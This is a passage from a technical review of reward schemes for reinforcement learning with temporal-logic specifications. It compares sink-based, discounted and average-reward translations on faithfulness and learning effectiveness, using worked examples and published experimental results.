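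Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, in which a state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the example, action α leads to an accepting state and action β leads to a non-accepting state, and the run stays forever in the state it reaches. The equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · V, so V = 1. The equation for the non-accepting state is V = γV, which forces V to be 0 if γ is below 1 but allows any value if γ is 1. When γ is 1, a learner that settles on V = 2 for the non-accepting state will choose β, even though β always fails.

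Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the correct values are the only solution if γ is below 1. The same holds when γ is 1 if we set the value to 0 in every non-accepting set of states where a run can settle, but a learner that doesn't know which transitions are possible can't identify those sets in advance.

Bozkurt and colleagues had already pointed out, for the sink scheme, that Q-learning without discounting can't lower any estimates if they all start at 1. Starting at 0 doesn't always help. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which action a takes an accepting transition and then either returns to the same state or ends in failure, with equal probability, while action b does nothing. At ζ = ½ the probability of reaching the sink is 2/3, but a few lucky tries can raise the estimate for a to nearly 1, and trying b then copies that estimate to b. Since b leads back to the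 same state, Q-learning updates b's estimate to a mixture of its old value and the best estimate in that state, so b's estimate can never fall.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The threshold for ζ depends on f_max and g, which the engineer can't compute without the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal (2026) point out in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that no fixed value of ζ can therefore be certified in advance.

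They propose an algorithm without ζ or γ that learns the probability of reaching a target directly. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other terminal states at 0, and updates the rest by Q-learning without a discount. Their convergence proof uses the expected time until the run ends in place of the discount factor. The proof requires that no end component cont  ains a non-terminal state, which also excludes idle actions like b. Collapsing each maximal end component into a single state brings any environment into this form. Finding those components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

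An engineer using the sink scheme can think of ζ as setting a horizon, measured in accepting transitions. The earlier policy that takes a hundred accepting transitions and then always fails earns 0.63 at ζ = 0.99 because the run usually reaches the sink before the policy fails. At ζ = 0.9999 its reward drops to 0.01, but a policy that fails after 10,000 accepting transitions earns 0.63.

A failure that can come at any time has a similar effect. The earlier loop, which breaks with probability δ at each step, earns about 0.91 at δ = 0.001 and ζ = 0.99, although it never succeeds. It lasts about 1,000 steps on average, but the coins stop the run after about 100 accepting transitions, usually before the loop breaks. (These numbers aren't from the papers either.)

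A learner choosing between this loop and Chance picks the loop until ζ reaches about 0.999, where stopping and breaking are equally likely at each step. The bound (1 − ζ) · f is useless at ζ = 0.99, because the loop takes 999 accepting transitions on average, which makes the bound about 10.

Rewarding loops that eventually break isn't always harmful. If every available loop breaks with some probability, as for the robot of Hasanbeig and colleagues that sometimes slips into an obstacle, all policies have satisfaction probability 0 and are equally good by the standard of faithfulness. At ζ = 0.99, a loop that breaks with probability 0.01 per step earns about 0.50, while one that lasts ten times as long earns 0.91. The learner would prefer the longer-lasting loop, as most engineers would want.

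### Almost always safe

In these examples, raising ζ far enough puts the policies in the right order. But no single ζ works for every policy if a policy can cause the failure with arbitrarily small probability, like the robot that gambles once in a million visits. The proof of the threshold doesn't cover this case because it assumes f has a maximum, which is true for positional policies but not for policies that randomise, where f is unbounded.

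The same thing happens in the environment where resting is always safe and jumping is always fatal, which Alur and colleagues use to prove that robust translations to discounted reward don't exist. Every safe step is an accepting transition, so at ζ = 0.99 a robot that jumps with probability 0.0001 at each step earns about 0.99, although it is certain to jump eventually. For any ζ, making the jumps rare enough brings the reward as close to 1 as we like.

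Their theorem doesn't cover choosing ζ with knowledge of the transition probabilities, but the jumping robot example shows that choosing it this way doesn't make the sink scheme robust.

The practical effect depends on what the learner returns. Q-learning normally produces a table from which the engineer takes the best action in each state. The resulting policy is positional, so here it either always rests or jumps at once, and these two policies have very different rewards. An algorithm that returns a randomised policy, or keeps exploring after training, can end up with the robot that jumps once in 10,000 steps.

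The theorem also doesn't cover average reward. Under the average reward for "never b" mentioned earlier, the robot that occasionally jumps earns 0.

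## Translations to average reward

The robot that occasionally jumps earns 0 because an average over an infinite run gives no weight to any finite part of it. The robot may collect a reward of 1 at each of its first million steps, but after the jump it gets 0 forever, and the average falls to 0.

Using average reward also removes the bias towards early reward. In the queue example, suppose the robot gets 0 until it first reaches g and 1 at every step from then on. If it arrives after T steps, its average over the first t steps is (t − T)/t, which tends to 1 as t grows, however large T is. Queueing therefore has an average reward of 1 for every q above 0, and gambling has an average reward of p.

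The proof that no discounted reward is faithful relies on the return changing only slightly when the transition probabilities change slightly. But the average reward of queueing, like the satisfaction probability, jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q rises above 0.

### "Eventually" and "never"

Alur and colleagues prove that a reward machine with average reward can express "eventually g" and "never b" exactly. Each takes a machine with two states and no parameters to tune. For "eventually g", the machine starts in a state that gives reward 0 and, when it reads g, moves permanently to a state that gives reward 1. For "never b", it starts in a state that gives 1 and, when it reads b, moves permanently to a state that gives 0. Successful runs average 1 and failing runs average 0, so a policy's expected average reward is the probability that it satisfies the specification.

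### "Again and again"

The specification GF g is harder to translate. If each visit to g earns a reward of 1, the average reward depends on how often the visits occur, and GF g allows them to become ever rarer. A robot that waits 10 steps before its next visit, then 100, then 1,000, and so on, satisfies GF g with an average reward of 0.

That robot could visit more often, so the example doesn't show that the reward is unfaithful. But some environments force long gaps between visits. Suppose the robot can either *gamble* or *patrol*. If it gambles, it goes with probability p to a g cell where it stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. If it patrols, it goes to a waiting cell. At each step there, it moves to another g cell with probability q and otherwise stays. From that g cell, it returns to the waiting cell. Patrolling satisfies GF g with probability 1 if q > 0.

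With p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, a reward of 1 per visit to g gives gambling an average of 0.9 and patrolling about 0.001. A machine with more memory can give 1 for each g and for the 99 steps after it, which raises patrolling's average to about 0.095. If the reward lasts for 10,000 steps, patrolling gets almost 1 and the learner chooses correctly, but at q = 0.00001 patrolling's average falls back to about 0.095. A machine that never stops giving 1 after a g would be worse, because a robot could visit g once, go to a dead end, and still collect 1 at every step.

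Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels is faithful for this specification in every environment. Such a machine has finitely many states, so during a long enough run of non-g labels it must start repeating a cycle of states. From then on, its rewards are the same whether or not g is still to come. When q is tiny, the patrolling robot spends nearly all its time in these cycles. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could handle all of LTL.

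### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answers this question. Its result on the petrol task shows why such a reward still needs memory. Every successful run consists of some idling at home, one trip to the station and back, and then idling forever. The trip is finite, so it doesn't affect the average, which is just the reward for idling. A car that never leaves home has the same average, even though it fails the task. Finite stretches don't affect the average in the queue either, but there that helped, while here it causes the problem.

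A three-state machine solves the problem by counting visits (none, one, or more) and giving a reward of 1 only in the state for one visit.

Le and colleagues also use an environment much like the patrol to show that memoryless rewards fail for "again and again" when the transition probabilities are unknown. If q = 0, waiting forever fails, so waiting must earn less than staying on g. But then a small enough q makes a good gamble look better than the patrol.

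### A reward machine that draws a map

For the general construction, we first assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. She can then find the accepting end components of the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton. The robot may idle inside such a component, so Le and colleagues reduce each one to a *simple* component, which has a single action in each state. This is always possible because, if a state has two actions, they can keep one that starts a path to an accepting state and remove the other, along with any states the robot can no longer reach.

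The machine gives 1 for every step in a simple component, as long as the robot takes the prescribed action. If the robot takes any other action there, the machine gives 0 forever after. A run that follows the prescribed actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the specification. The reward doesn't depend on how often the run visits accepting states. The patrolling robot, for example, earns 1 at every step in the waiting cell.

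This reward could be wrong if the possible transitions are unknown. If q = 0, the waiting cell is a dead end and should earn nothing. The machine therefore records every product transition the run has taken and searches this partial map for simple components. It gives no reward in the waiting cell until the robot has gone to g and back. It also keeps a flag that switches the reward off when the robot deviates from a prescribed action. A new transition switches the reward on again, because the larger map may contain different components.

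The map can be wrong for a while. Suppose one action in a loop leads to a trap once in a thousand tries. Until that happens, the loop looks safe and the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. But if the robot keeps repeating the loop, it will fall into the trap with probability 1, and its earlier rewards will not affect the long-run average.

Le and colleagues prove that, in every environment, no policy's average reward from this machine exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that for every policy π there is a policy π′ whose average reward is at least Sat(π). The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that attains the former also attains the latter. The translation is also robust with ε′ = ε, so a policy within 0.01 of the highest average reward is within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities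 are.

It isn't order-preserving, however. Suppose the four-cell robot can also wait in cell 0, and does so for one step between trips to cell 3. It still satisfies the specification with probability 1. But waiting isn't the prescribed action, so once the map stops growing, the robot gets no more reward and its average is 0.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem about machines that read only labels, because this machine reads the environment's states and actions.

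The machine can have a very large number of states. The four-cell robot has five combinations of cell and action, two automaton states, and four cells where each action might lead. That makes 40 conceivable transitions and 2⁴⁰ possible maps, or about a trillion. The machine also tracks the automaton state and the flag, so it has four times as many states as there are maps. Most of these maps contain transitions that don't exist, and software can store the current map without listing the others. But a learner with a table of values has separate entries for each map, so what it learns with one map doesn't carry over when the map grows. If the engineer knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

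### Optimal from some round on

The usual algorithms for average reward are guaranteed to converge only if the environment has a suitable structure, typically that the learner can get from any state to any other. The product of the environment and a reward machine generally lacks this property. A car that has been to the petrol station can't return to the machine state that means "no visits yet". Similarly, transitions are never removed from the map, so the learner can't return to an earlier version of it.

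Le and colleagues therefore use the series of discounted problems mentioned earlier, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k. In each round they call an existing algorithm that returns a policy within 1/k of the best discounted return, except with probability at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. As with the sink scheme, there is a gap between the best positional policies and the rest, here in average reward. Once γ is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough compared with the gap, every successful round returns an optimal policy. So from some round k₀ on, every returned policy is optimal.

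The value of k₀ depends on the environment, and nothing in the procedure shows when k₀ has passed. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that the analysis relies on discount factors, which are unconnected to the environment's structure, and so gives no insight into when optimal policies emerge. They also point out that the method has no implementation, and Le and colleagues report no experiments. Both criticisms seem fair.

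Palasamudram and colleagues understate the guarantee when they describe it as convergence in value only, since the theorem establishes that the policies are exactly optimal from k₀ on. As an alternative, they propose an algorithm for reachability that refines its estimates of the environment's parameters.

### Learning in a single lifetime

Le and colleagues' procedure can restart the environment, but a robot in a factory may have to learn in one uninterrupted run. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) presents a translation for this setting. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) extends it, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published that paper in March 2026.

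They assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other. Without resets, a learner needs something like this to recover from its mistakes.

They also restrict the specification to *absolute liveness*. A specification has this property if it is satisfiable and adding any finite beginning to a sequence that satisfies it gives another sequence that satisfies it. F g, GF g and FG g qualify. "Never b", the petrol task and the four-cell robot's specification don't. Writing F φ turns any satisfiable specification φ into an absolute liveness specification, but it changes the task. For example, "eventually, never b again" allows any finite number of visits to b.

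Under these two assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because if the specification can be satisfied at all, the robot can reach a place from which to satisfy it, whatever has happened so far. A reward of 1 per accepting transition is therefore much safer here than it was for the four-cell robot. No risk has permanent consequences in a communicating environment, so a robot that prefers a faster loop can always reach it.

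The product may still not be communicating. For example, an automaton for (FG a) or (FG not-a) has to commit to one disjunct and can't switch to the other afterward. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. For an absolute liveness specification, finitely many resets are harmless, because everything before the last one is only a finite prefix.

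Each reset gives a negative reward c, which must be negative enough to stop the robot from resetting forever. Suppose the specification is (FG a) or (GF g). The robot can patrol a route that passes g once every 100 steps, or walk laps through 20 a cells and one cell with no label. Walking laps satisfies neither FG a nor GF g. But a robot that commits to "a forever" at the start of each lap and resets at the end collects about 20 rewards per lap, so its average reward is higher than the patrol's unless c is about −20 or lower. Kazemi and colleagues prove that every c below some threshold works, but this threshold, like the one for ζ, depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

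Their proof covers only positional policies on the product. They give the example of FG a in an environment with two cells, one labeled a. A robot could stay on a for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. This violates FG a, but the robot's average reward is the same as if it stayed on a forever, because the resets become ever rarer. Le and colleagues' machine would give this robot an average reward of 0, since repeated deviations switch the reward off permanently once the map is complete.

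To learn in one run, Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount factor with a running estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the algorithm computes

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

then adds α · d to Q(s, a) and η · α · d to r̄, where α is the learning rate and η is a positive constant. A step thus counts as good only if it does better than the average. The software builds the product as it goes and resets the automaton automatically whenever no accepting transition is reachable from its current state.

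### A second reward

An engineer often wants a robot to satisfy a specification and also do well on another measure, such as energy use. Kazemi and colleagues extend their method to maximise a second average reward among the policies that best satisfy the specification.

Sometimes only a policy with infinite memory can achieve this. Suppose the specification is GF a, and the robot earns the second reward only by staying in a cell without the label a. If it stays there for k steps between visits to a, its average is k/(k + 2), which is below 1 for any fixed k. A robot that keeps increasing k still visits a infinitely often but reaches an average of 1, because the visits become too rare to lower the long-run average.

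Their construction adds one bit to the learner's state. While the bit is 0, the robot collects the second reward. At each step the bit switches to 1 with probability β, and the robot then receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition, which switches the bit back to 0. The robot can also escape these penalties by resetting, but the reset carries a large penalty of its own. For small enough β and a large enough reset penalty, the best positional policy satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and comes within any chosen ε of the best second reward. Letting β shrink towards 0 while the robot runs that policy removes the remaining difference.

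In seven test environments, every learned policy satisfied its specification with probability 1. The second reward averaged 0.999 in the two-cell example, where the optimum is 1. The optimum is 0 in the other six, and the results ranged from −0.100 to 0.004. (The values slightly above the optimum presumably reflect finite measurements.)

### Comparison with discounted schemes

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, both trained by Q-learning. In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and environment and trained each for 10 million steps. In many environments, no combination for the discounted schemes produced a policy with a positive satisfaction probability. In every environment, some combinations for the average-reward method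 reached probability 1, though others failed.

This doesn't show that averaging itself caused the difference in results, because the average-reward method could reset its automaton, while the other two could get stuck after a bad commitment. A discounted scheme with the same reset action would have been a useful comparison.

In the second experiment, the discounted schemes could reset the environment, and the researchers tuned all the settings by hand. A model checker confirmed that the learned policies were optimal. The table gives training times in seconds, averaged over five runs. It omits two environments that every method learned within 0.03 seconds.

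| Environment | Product states | Average reward | Sink scheme | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

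Kazemi and colleagues call their method competitive, which is reasonable for the smaller environments. It was the slowest of the three methods on the two largest, taking about five times as long as either alternative on doublegrid, although it had to learn without resets. A reset penalty of c = −1 was enough in eight of the ten environments, but the penalty had to be tuned to −150 for adverse.

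## What it means for a reward to be effective

Training times and tuned penalties concern the second requirement, effectiveness, for which there is no theorem. In their 2020 paper on reward schemes, Hahn and colleagues ask for a reward that helps "mainstream RL algorithms (such as Q-learning)" find optimal policies reliably and quickly. They don't say how quickly, how often a learner may fail, or which other algorithms count as mainstream. So nobody can prove that a reward is effective in this sense, but researchers can test parts of the idea.

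They say that effective rewards should arrive early and often, produce returns that vary little between runs, and work with unmodified off-the-shelf algorithms. Their results suggest two more criteria: whether the learner's estimates converge, and how much depends on settings the engineer has to choose.

The table compares the three versions of the sink scheme at ζ = 0.99. The last row comes from the paper's experiments, and the others follow from the definitions.

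| | Sink | Total reward | Acceptance discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward for a policy that always succeeds | at the 100th accepting transition, on average | at the first | at the first |
| Standard deviation of that policy's return, divided by its mean | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Highest estimate that Q-learning can reach from 0 at γ = 1 | 1 | no limit | 100 |
| Works with an unmodified learner | yes | yes | only if the learner allows the discount to vary |
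| Environments, out of 11, where the learned values favoured a bad setting | 6 | 7 | 2 |

### Waiting for the first reward

Raising ζ to 0.9999 increases the sink version's average wait for a reward to 10,000 accepting transitions. Suppose the robot takes an accepting transition every ten steps and each training episode stops after 1,000 steps, so an episode contains up to 100 accepting transitions. The chance that an episode yields any reward is then 63% at ζ = 0.99 but only 1% at ζ = 0.9999. The other two versions give a reward at the first accepting transition regardless of ζ.

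Q-learning learns slowly from late rewards because each update passes information back by a single step. If only the last step of a long route earns a reward, the first success changes only the table entry for that step, and the learner needs another success to change the entry for the step before it.

Chang and Bansal ran undiscounted Q-learning on a benchmark where the goal is 76 steps from the start. After 280 million samples, the estimate for the starting state was still off by 1.0, the largest possible error, although every episode had reached the goal. When they instead stored each episode and applied the same updates from the last step to the first, the error disappeared within 215 samples. The forward version was especially slow because their learning rate was 1/N at the N-th visit, which makes each estimate the plain average of all its update targets so far, including the early zeros.

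The reward was the same in both cases, so effectiveness depends on the learner as well as the reward. But reversing the updates doesn't always help this much. The benchmark with 215 samples has a best success probability of 1. On two others, where the best probability is about a half, the reversed version needed roughly 10,000 and 10 million samples.

### Noise from the coins

The sink and total-reward versions toss a coin at each accepting transition, which adds randomness unrelated to the environment, in an amount that depends on the policy. Here is the standard deviation of the return, divided by its mean, for three policies, again at ζ = 0.99: one that always succeeds, the earlier *Chance* (succeeds half the time, otherwise fails before any accepting transition), and the earlier *Sprint* (20 accepting transitions, then certain failure).

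| Policy | Sink | Total reward | Acceptance discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Chance | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Sprint | 2.12 | 0.25 | 0 |

The sink version does badly on Sprint because its return is always 0 or 1, and Sprint reaches the sink in only 18% of runs. Acceptance discounting replaces the coins with their average, leaving only the variation from the environment and the policy. Its return never varies more, relative to the mean, than the returns of the other two versions.

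The noise also affects Q-learning, which updates from single steps rather than whole returns. In a loop where every step is an accepting transition, the correct value under total reward is 100, but each update moves the estimate towards 1 if the coin ended the run and towards 101 if it didn't. Under acceptance discounting, the target is always 1 + 0.99 · 100 = 100.

This noise slows learning and also tends to make Q-learning overestimate values. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

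### Estimates that rise and never fall

Without discounting, overestimates can become permanent, as in Hahn and colleagues' earlier example with an idle action. Action a takes an accepting transition and then returns to state 0 or enters a dead end with equal probability, while action b does nothing. They set ζ = α = ½ and γ = 1 and start all estimates at 0.

The correct value V of state 0 is easy to work out. In the sink version, a reaches the sink with probability ½, returns to state 0 with probability ¼, and hits the dead end with probability ¼. So

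V = ½ + ¼V,

which gives V = 2/3. Under total reward, every a earns 1, so V = 1 + ¼V and V = 4/3. Acceptance discounting gives 4/3 as well.

Now suppose the learner's first three tries of a all reach the sink by luck. Its estimate for a goes from 0 to ½, ¾ and ⅞. It then tries b three times. Each try moves b's estimate halfway towards the highest estimate in state 0, so b's estimate goes to 0.44, 0.66 and 0.77. Later failures lower a's estimate, but b's is now above 2/3 and can't fall. Longer lucky streaks push b's estimate closer to 1.

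The example uses a fixed learning rate α. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires learning rates that shrink, but shrinking α wouldn't remove the problem. If the estimate for b is some v above 2/3, trying b leaves it unchanged, and the average target for a is ½ + v/4, which is below v. The estimates can therefore settle with b at any v from 2/3 to 1.

Total reward is worse because, with α fixed at ½, the estimates almost surely grow without limit. When a returns to state 0, its target is 1 plus the highest current estimate, so a run of such returns raises a's estimate from 0 to ½, 1, 1½ and so on. Trying b then copies the gain into b's estimate, which keeps it, and the next run builds on that value. (The paper swaps the two actions at this point.) Under acceptance discounting, the target is 1 plus half the highest estimate, so no estimate can pass 2.

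The errors do no harm in this environment because every policy has satisfaction probability 0. But suppose the learner can instead take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.8. The gamble's sink reward is 0.8, which is more than 2/3, so the reward is faithful. A learner whose estimate for b has risen to 0.95 will still go to state 0, where it can never succeed.

The *Mungojerrie* paper by Hahn and colleagues permits γ = 1 only when the run is certain to end. This example does not meet that condition, because a robot that always chooses b never ends its run.

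### When the equation has several solutions

The false values come from the problem that Xuan and colleagues found. A robot that always chooses b stays in a hopeless set, meaning a set of states without accepting transitions. At γ = 1, any value solves the Bellman equation there. For a fixed policy, setting the values in such sets to 0 leaves only the correct solution.

That suggests starting every estimate at 0, and for a single policy this works. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, study the two-discount scheme with γ = 1 when the transition probabilities are known. They start all values at 0 and apply the Bellman equation to every state, round after round. After k rounds the error, as a fraction of the largest true value, is at most

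(1 − (1 − γ_B) · εⁿ)^⌊k/(n+1)⌋,

where ε is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities and n counts the non-accepting states outside the hopeless sets. Only accepting states discount anything, but a run from any of the n other states has some chance of reaching one, or of dropping into a hopeless set, within n steps. Over enough rounds this shrinks the error everywhere.

The guarantee can be weak. With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n = 3, the bound halves only about every 277,000 rounds, while the ordinary bound γᵏ at γ = 0.99999 halves every 69,000.

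It also doesn't help Q-learning in the example, even though the estimates started at 0. If the learner evaluated "always b" on its own, its estimate for b would stay at 0. But Q-learning takes the maximum over actions, so b's estimate picks up value from a and gets stuck there.

### Just below 1

A discount factor below 1 removes the false resting points, because b's target is then γ times the highest estimate and b's estimate can no longer sustain itself. Hahn and colleagues justify discounting with the standard result that policies optimal for every γ close enough to 1, known as Blackwell-optimal policies, also earn the highest total reward. An engineer can therefore use ordinary Q-learning and treat γ as another setting.

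For each fixed γ, the learning rates have to shrink until the estimates settle before γ can move towards 1. Taking the limit γ → 1 first brings back the undiscounted problem and its false solutions.

How close to 1 does γ have to be? For the four-cell robot with p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.99 in the sink version, always shuttling is worth

0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ²),

and gambling at once is worth

0.9 · 0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ).

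As γ rises towards 1, shuttling overtakes gambling at about γ = 0.9987. The general bound that Hahn and colleagues cite is far stricter. The robot's product has five states, including the sink, and its probabilities are multiples of 0.001, so the bound requires 1 − γ to be below about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. Standard double-precision arithmetic would round such a γ to exactly 1, which doesn't work, so the bound shows that a suitable γ exists but doesn't help in choosing one.

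A γ very close to 1 also brings back a milder form of the original problem. Each time the learner tries b, an inflated estimate for b is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1, reducing the estimate from 1 to 2/3 takes about 400 tries at γ = 0.99 and about 400,000 at γ = 0.99999.

### The 2020 experiment

Hahn and colleagues used γ = 0.99999 in their main experimental comparison of these rewards. They ran Q-learning in 11 small environments with four rewards: the sink version, total reward, acceptance discounting, and the simple reward of 1 per accepting transition, which they knew to be unfaithful. For each reward, they tried many combinations of ζ, exploration rate, learning rate (with and without decay), number of episodes and episode length, with three runs per combination. The 207,900 runs took more than 100 days of processor time. If they divided the runs evenly, they tried 1,575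 combinations per reward in each environment.

They picked the best settings in two stages. In the first, they used only information that a learner in an unknown environment would have. They took the highest learned value of the starting state as an estimate of the maximum reward, and discarded settings whose average was not within 5% of it. In the second, they used a model checker and discarded settings whose policies did not have a satisfaction probability within 1% of the best.

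For eight of the environments, the table gives the training time in seconds of the fastest setting that passed both tests. A star means that the fastest setting to pass the first test failed the second.

| Environment | Product states | Sink | Total reward | Acceptance discounting | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| riskReward | 8 | 0.05* | 0.30 | 0.07* | 0.97 |
| deferred | 41 | 0.11 | 0.23* | 0.12 | 1.43 |
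| frozenSmall | 48 | 0.48* | 1.08* | 0.38 | 8.74 |
| grid5x5 | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34* | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98* | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windy | 240 | 3.64* | 35.18* | 1.14 | 18.64 |
| windyStoch | 260 | 52.28* | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| othergrid6 | 352 | 1.17* | 12.77* | 1.70 | 44.58 |

Across the 11 environments, the sink version was fastest or tied for fastest in seven and acceptance discounting in four. The widest gap was on windyStoch, where acceptance discounting was about 12 times as fast. Sparse rewards evidently didn't hurt much in environments this small. Acceptance discounting had fewer stars, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to its lower variance.

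Total reward did poorly even though its rewards are dense. In some runs the learned value of the starting state was about 3.5 times the true maximum. The first test worsened the results by keeping the settings with the highest learned values, which were the most inflated. Hahn and colleagues attribute the problem to Q-learning's tendency to overestimate, the high variance of total reward, and the weak effect of a discount so close to 1. They suggest trying double Q-learning, a variant whose estimates tend to be too low.

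The comparison is somewhat unfair to total reward, though. In ten of the 11 environments, the best satisfaction probability is 1, so the correct value of the starting state is almost at the ceiling for the sink version and for acceptance discounting. Learners that start below the ceiling then have hardly any room to overestimate that value. In these environments, only total reward and the simple reward could lead to overestimating by much. On frozenSmall, where the best probability is 0.823, the sink version and acceptance discounting also left room for overestimation.

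### The right policy from the wrong reward

The simple reward has no stars in any of the 11 environments. It was the most reliable reward by this measure even though it is the only unfaithful one, so doing well on the measure does not show that a reward is faithful.

In the riskReward environment, which is the four-cell robot at p = 0.9, the risky policy maximises the simple reward. Q-learning found the safe policy instead, and Hahn and colleagues concluded that this was because the learning hadn't converged.

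The size of the returns supports this. At γ = 0.99999, the safe policy has a return of about 50,000 and the gamble about 90,000. A single update can raise the highest estimate in the table by at most α, so with α = 0.1 the learner needs at least 500,000 updates to get from 0 to 50,000. Until then, its estimates probably reflect how often it has tried each action more than the action's value. With enough further training, it would have switched to the gamble, and its satisfaction probability would have dropped from 1 to 0.9.

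The experiment can show that a fast and correct setting exists for each reward and environment, but not that an engineer would find it. The reported times are the best from a very large search and don't count the search itself. The second test also needs the transition probabilities, which the learner is supposed to do without. An engineer with only the first test would have picked a bad setting in 15 of the 44 combinations of reward and environment.

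It is even less informative about whether a faithful ζ slows learning. In theory, every ζ is faithful when some policy succeeds with probability 1. Such a policy exists in ten of the 11 environments, so a low ζ was as legitimate there as a high one.

The random sampling that Kazemi and colleagues later used is more informative about sensitivity to settings than the best result of a search. But they sampled only without environment resets, and the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme need resets for their guarantees.

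### With neural networks

Hahn and colleagues say they don't know whether total reward's problems carry over to other learning algorithms. No one seems to have tested the three versions side by side yet with a deep neural network in place of the table. The recent work that uses such networks gives indirect evidence.

Sparsity is a bigger problem there. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, train controllers for simulated robots with continuous movements. They start from the two-discount reward, which is faithful for suitable settings, but report that its sparsity makes learning extremely difficult, since a learner may have to explore for a long time before it gets any reward. None of the three versions helps, because none gives a reward before the first accepting transition. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin therefore let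 labels change gradually instead of switching on and off, so that a differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change of action would affect the reward. Their method achieved up to twice the returns of the on/off baselines. The designer can bound the difference between the two objectives, so most of the gain should come from effectiveness. But they compare returns, not satisfaction probabilities, and the method needs a differentiable simulator.

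Others give up the faithful discount. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) trains one network on many LTL tasks with a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and a fixed γ, "as is common in RL", although a fixed discount fails in the four-cell robot example. The paper acknowledges that eventual discounting, the later name for acceptance discounting, yields optimal policies in theory. It also adds a penalty of −1 when the automaton reaches a state from which success is impossible, so that the network can learn from failed episodes. Because returns can exceed 1 on only some types of task, training also has to normalise the rewards.

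Typical values of γ are lower as well. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for networks that learn many LTL tasks, lists γ = 0.998 among its training settings, with 200 million environment steps per run. At this γ, a reward 500 steps away counts for 37% of its value. This γ is also below the four-cell robot's threshold of 0.9987, so even the sink version with ζ = 0.99 would teach the robot to gamble.

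The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical, partly because they need too many samples and partly because nobody knows how to choose the settings their guarantees depend on. The difficulty of choosing settings also applies to settings other than ζ and γ. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a different reward from specifications and trains with PPO, a standard algorithm for neural-network policies. On one task, the satisfaction rate was 0.64 with a reward scale of 1 and 0.98 with a scale of 10. On two harder tasks, changing the scale from 5 to 2.5 made little clear difference, but lowering the discount inside an added progress reward from 1 to 0.995 cut one of the satisfaction rates from 0.64 to 0.

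Multiplying every reward by ten does not change how policies rank, so the original and scaled rewards are equally faithful under any definition. A learner can still learn much less from one than from the other.

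## How the two requirements pull against each other

Rescaling a reward affects only how well a learner learns from it. The parameters ζ and γ affect faithfulness as well, and this suggests a trade-off between the two requirements:

1. Faithfulness needs ζ or γ to be above some threshold.
2. The threshold depends on transition probabilities that the engineer doesn't know.
3. Moving ζ or γ towards 1 delays the reward and slows the convergence of the learner's estimates.
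4. So a setting that is safe for every environment is slow in most of them.

No fixed value below 1 is safe in every environment, so the engineer has to choose one high enough for the worst environment they expect.

### When there is a threshold

The threshold for ζ in the sink scheme depends on the environment, as the example of the loop that breaks with probability δ showed. Rough bounds are enough to choose ζ, however, so *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* goes too far when it concludes that choosing a suitable discount is impossible "without prior knowledge of the exact probability transition functions". The proof for the sink scheme only requires (1 − ζ) · f_max to be smaller than the gap g. If an engineer knows that no positional policy takes more than 50 transient accepting transitions on average, and that the best policies beat the rest by at least 0.1, any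 ζ above 0.998 is high enough.

The average-reward translation in the same paper has no parameter to set, but its learning algorithm solves discounted problems with increasing values of γ. The unknown threshold therefore remains, but in the learning algorithm rather than the translation.

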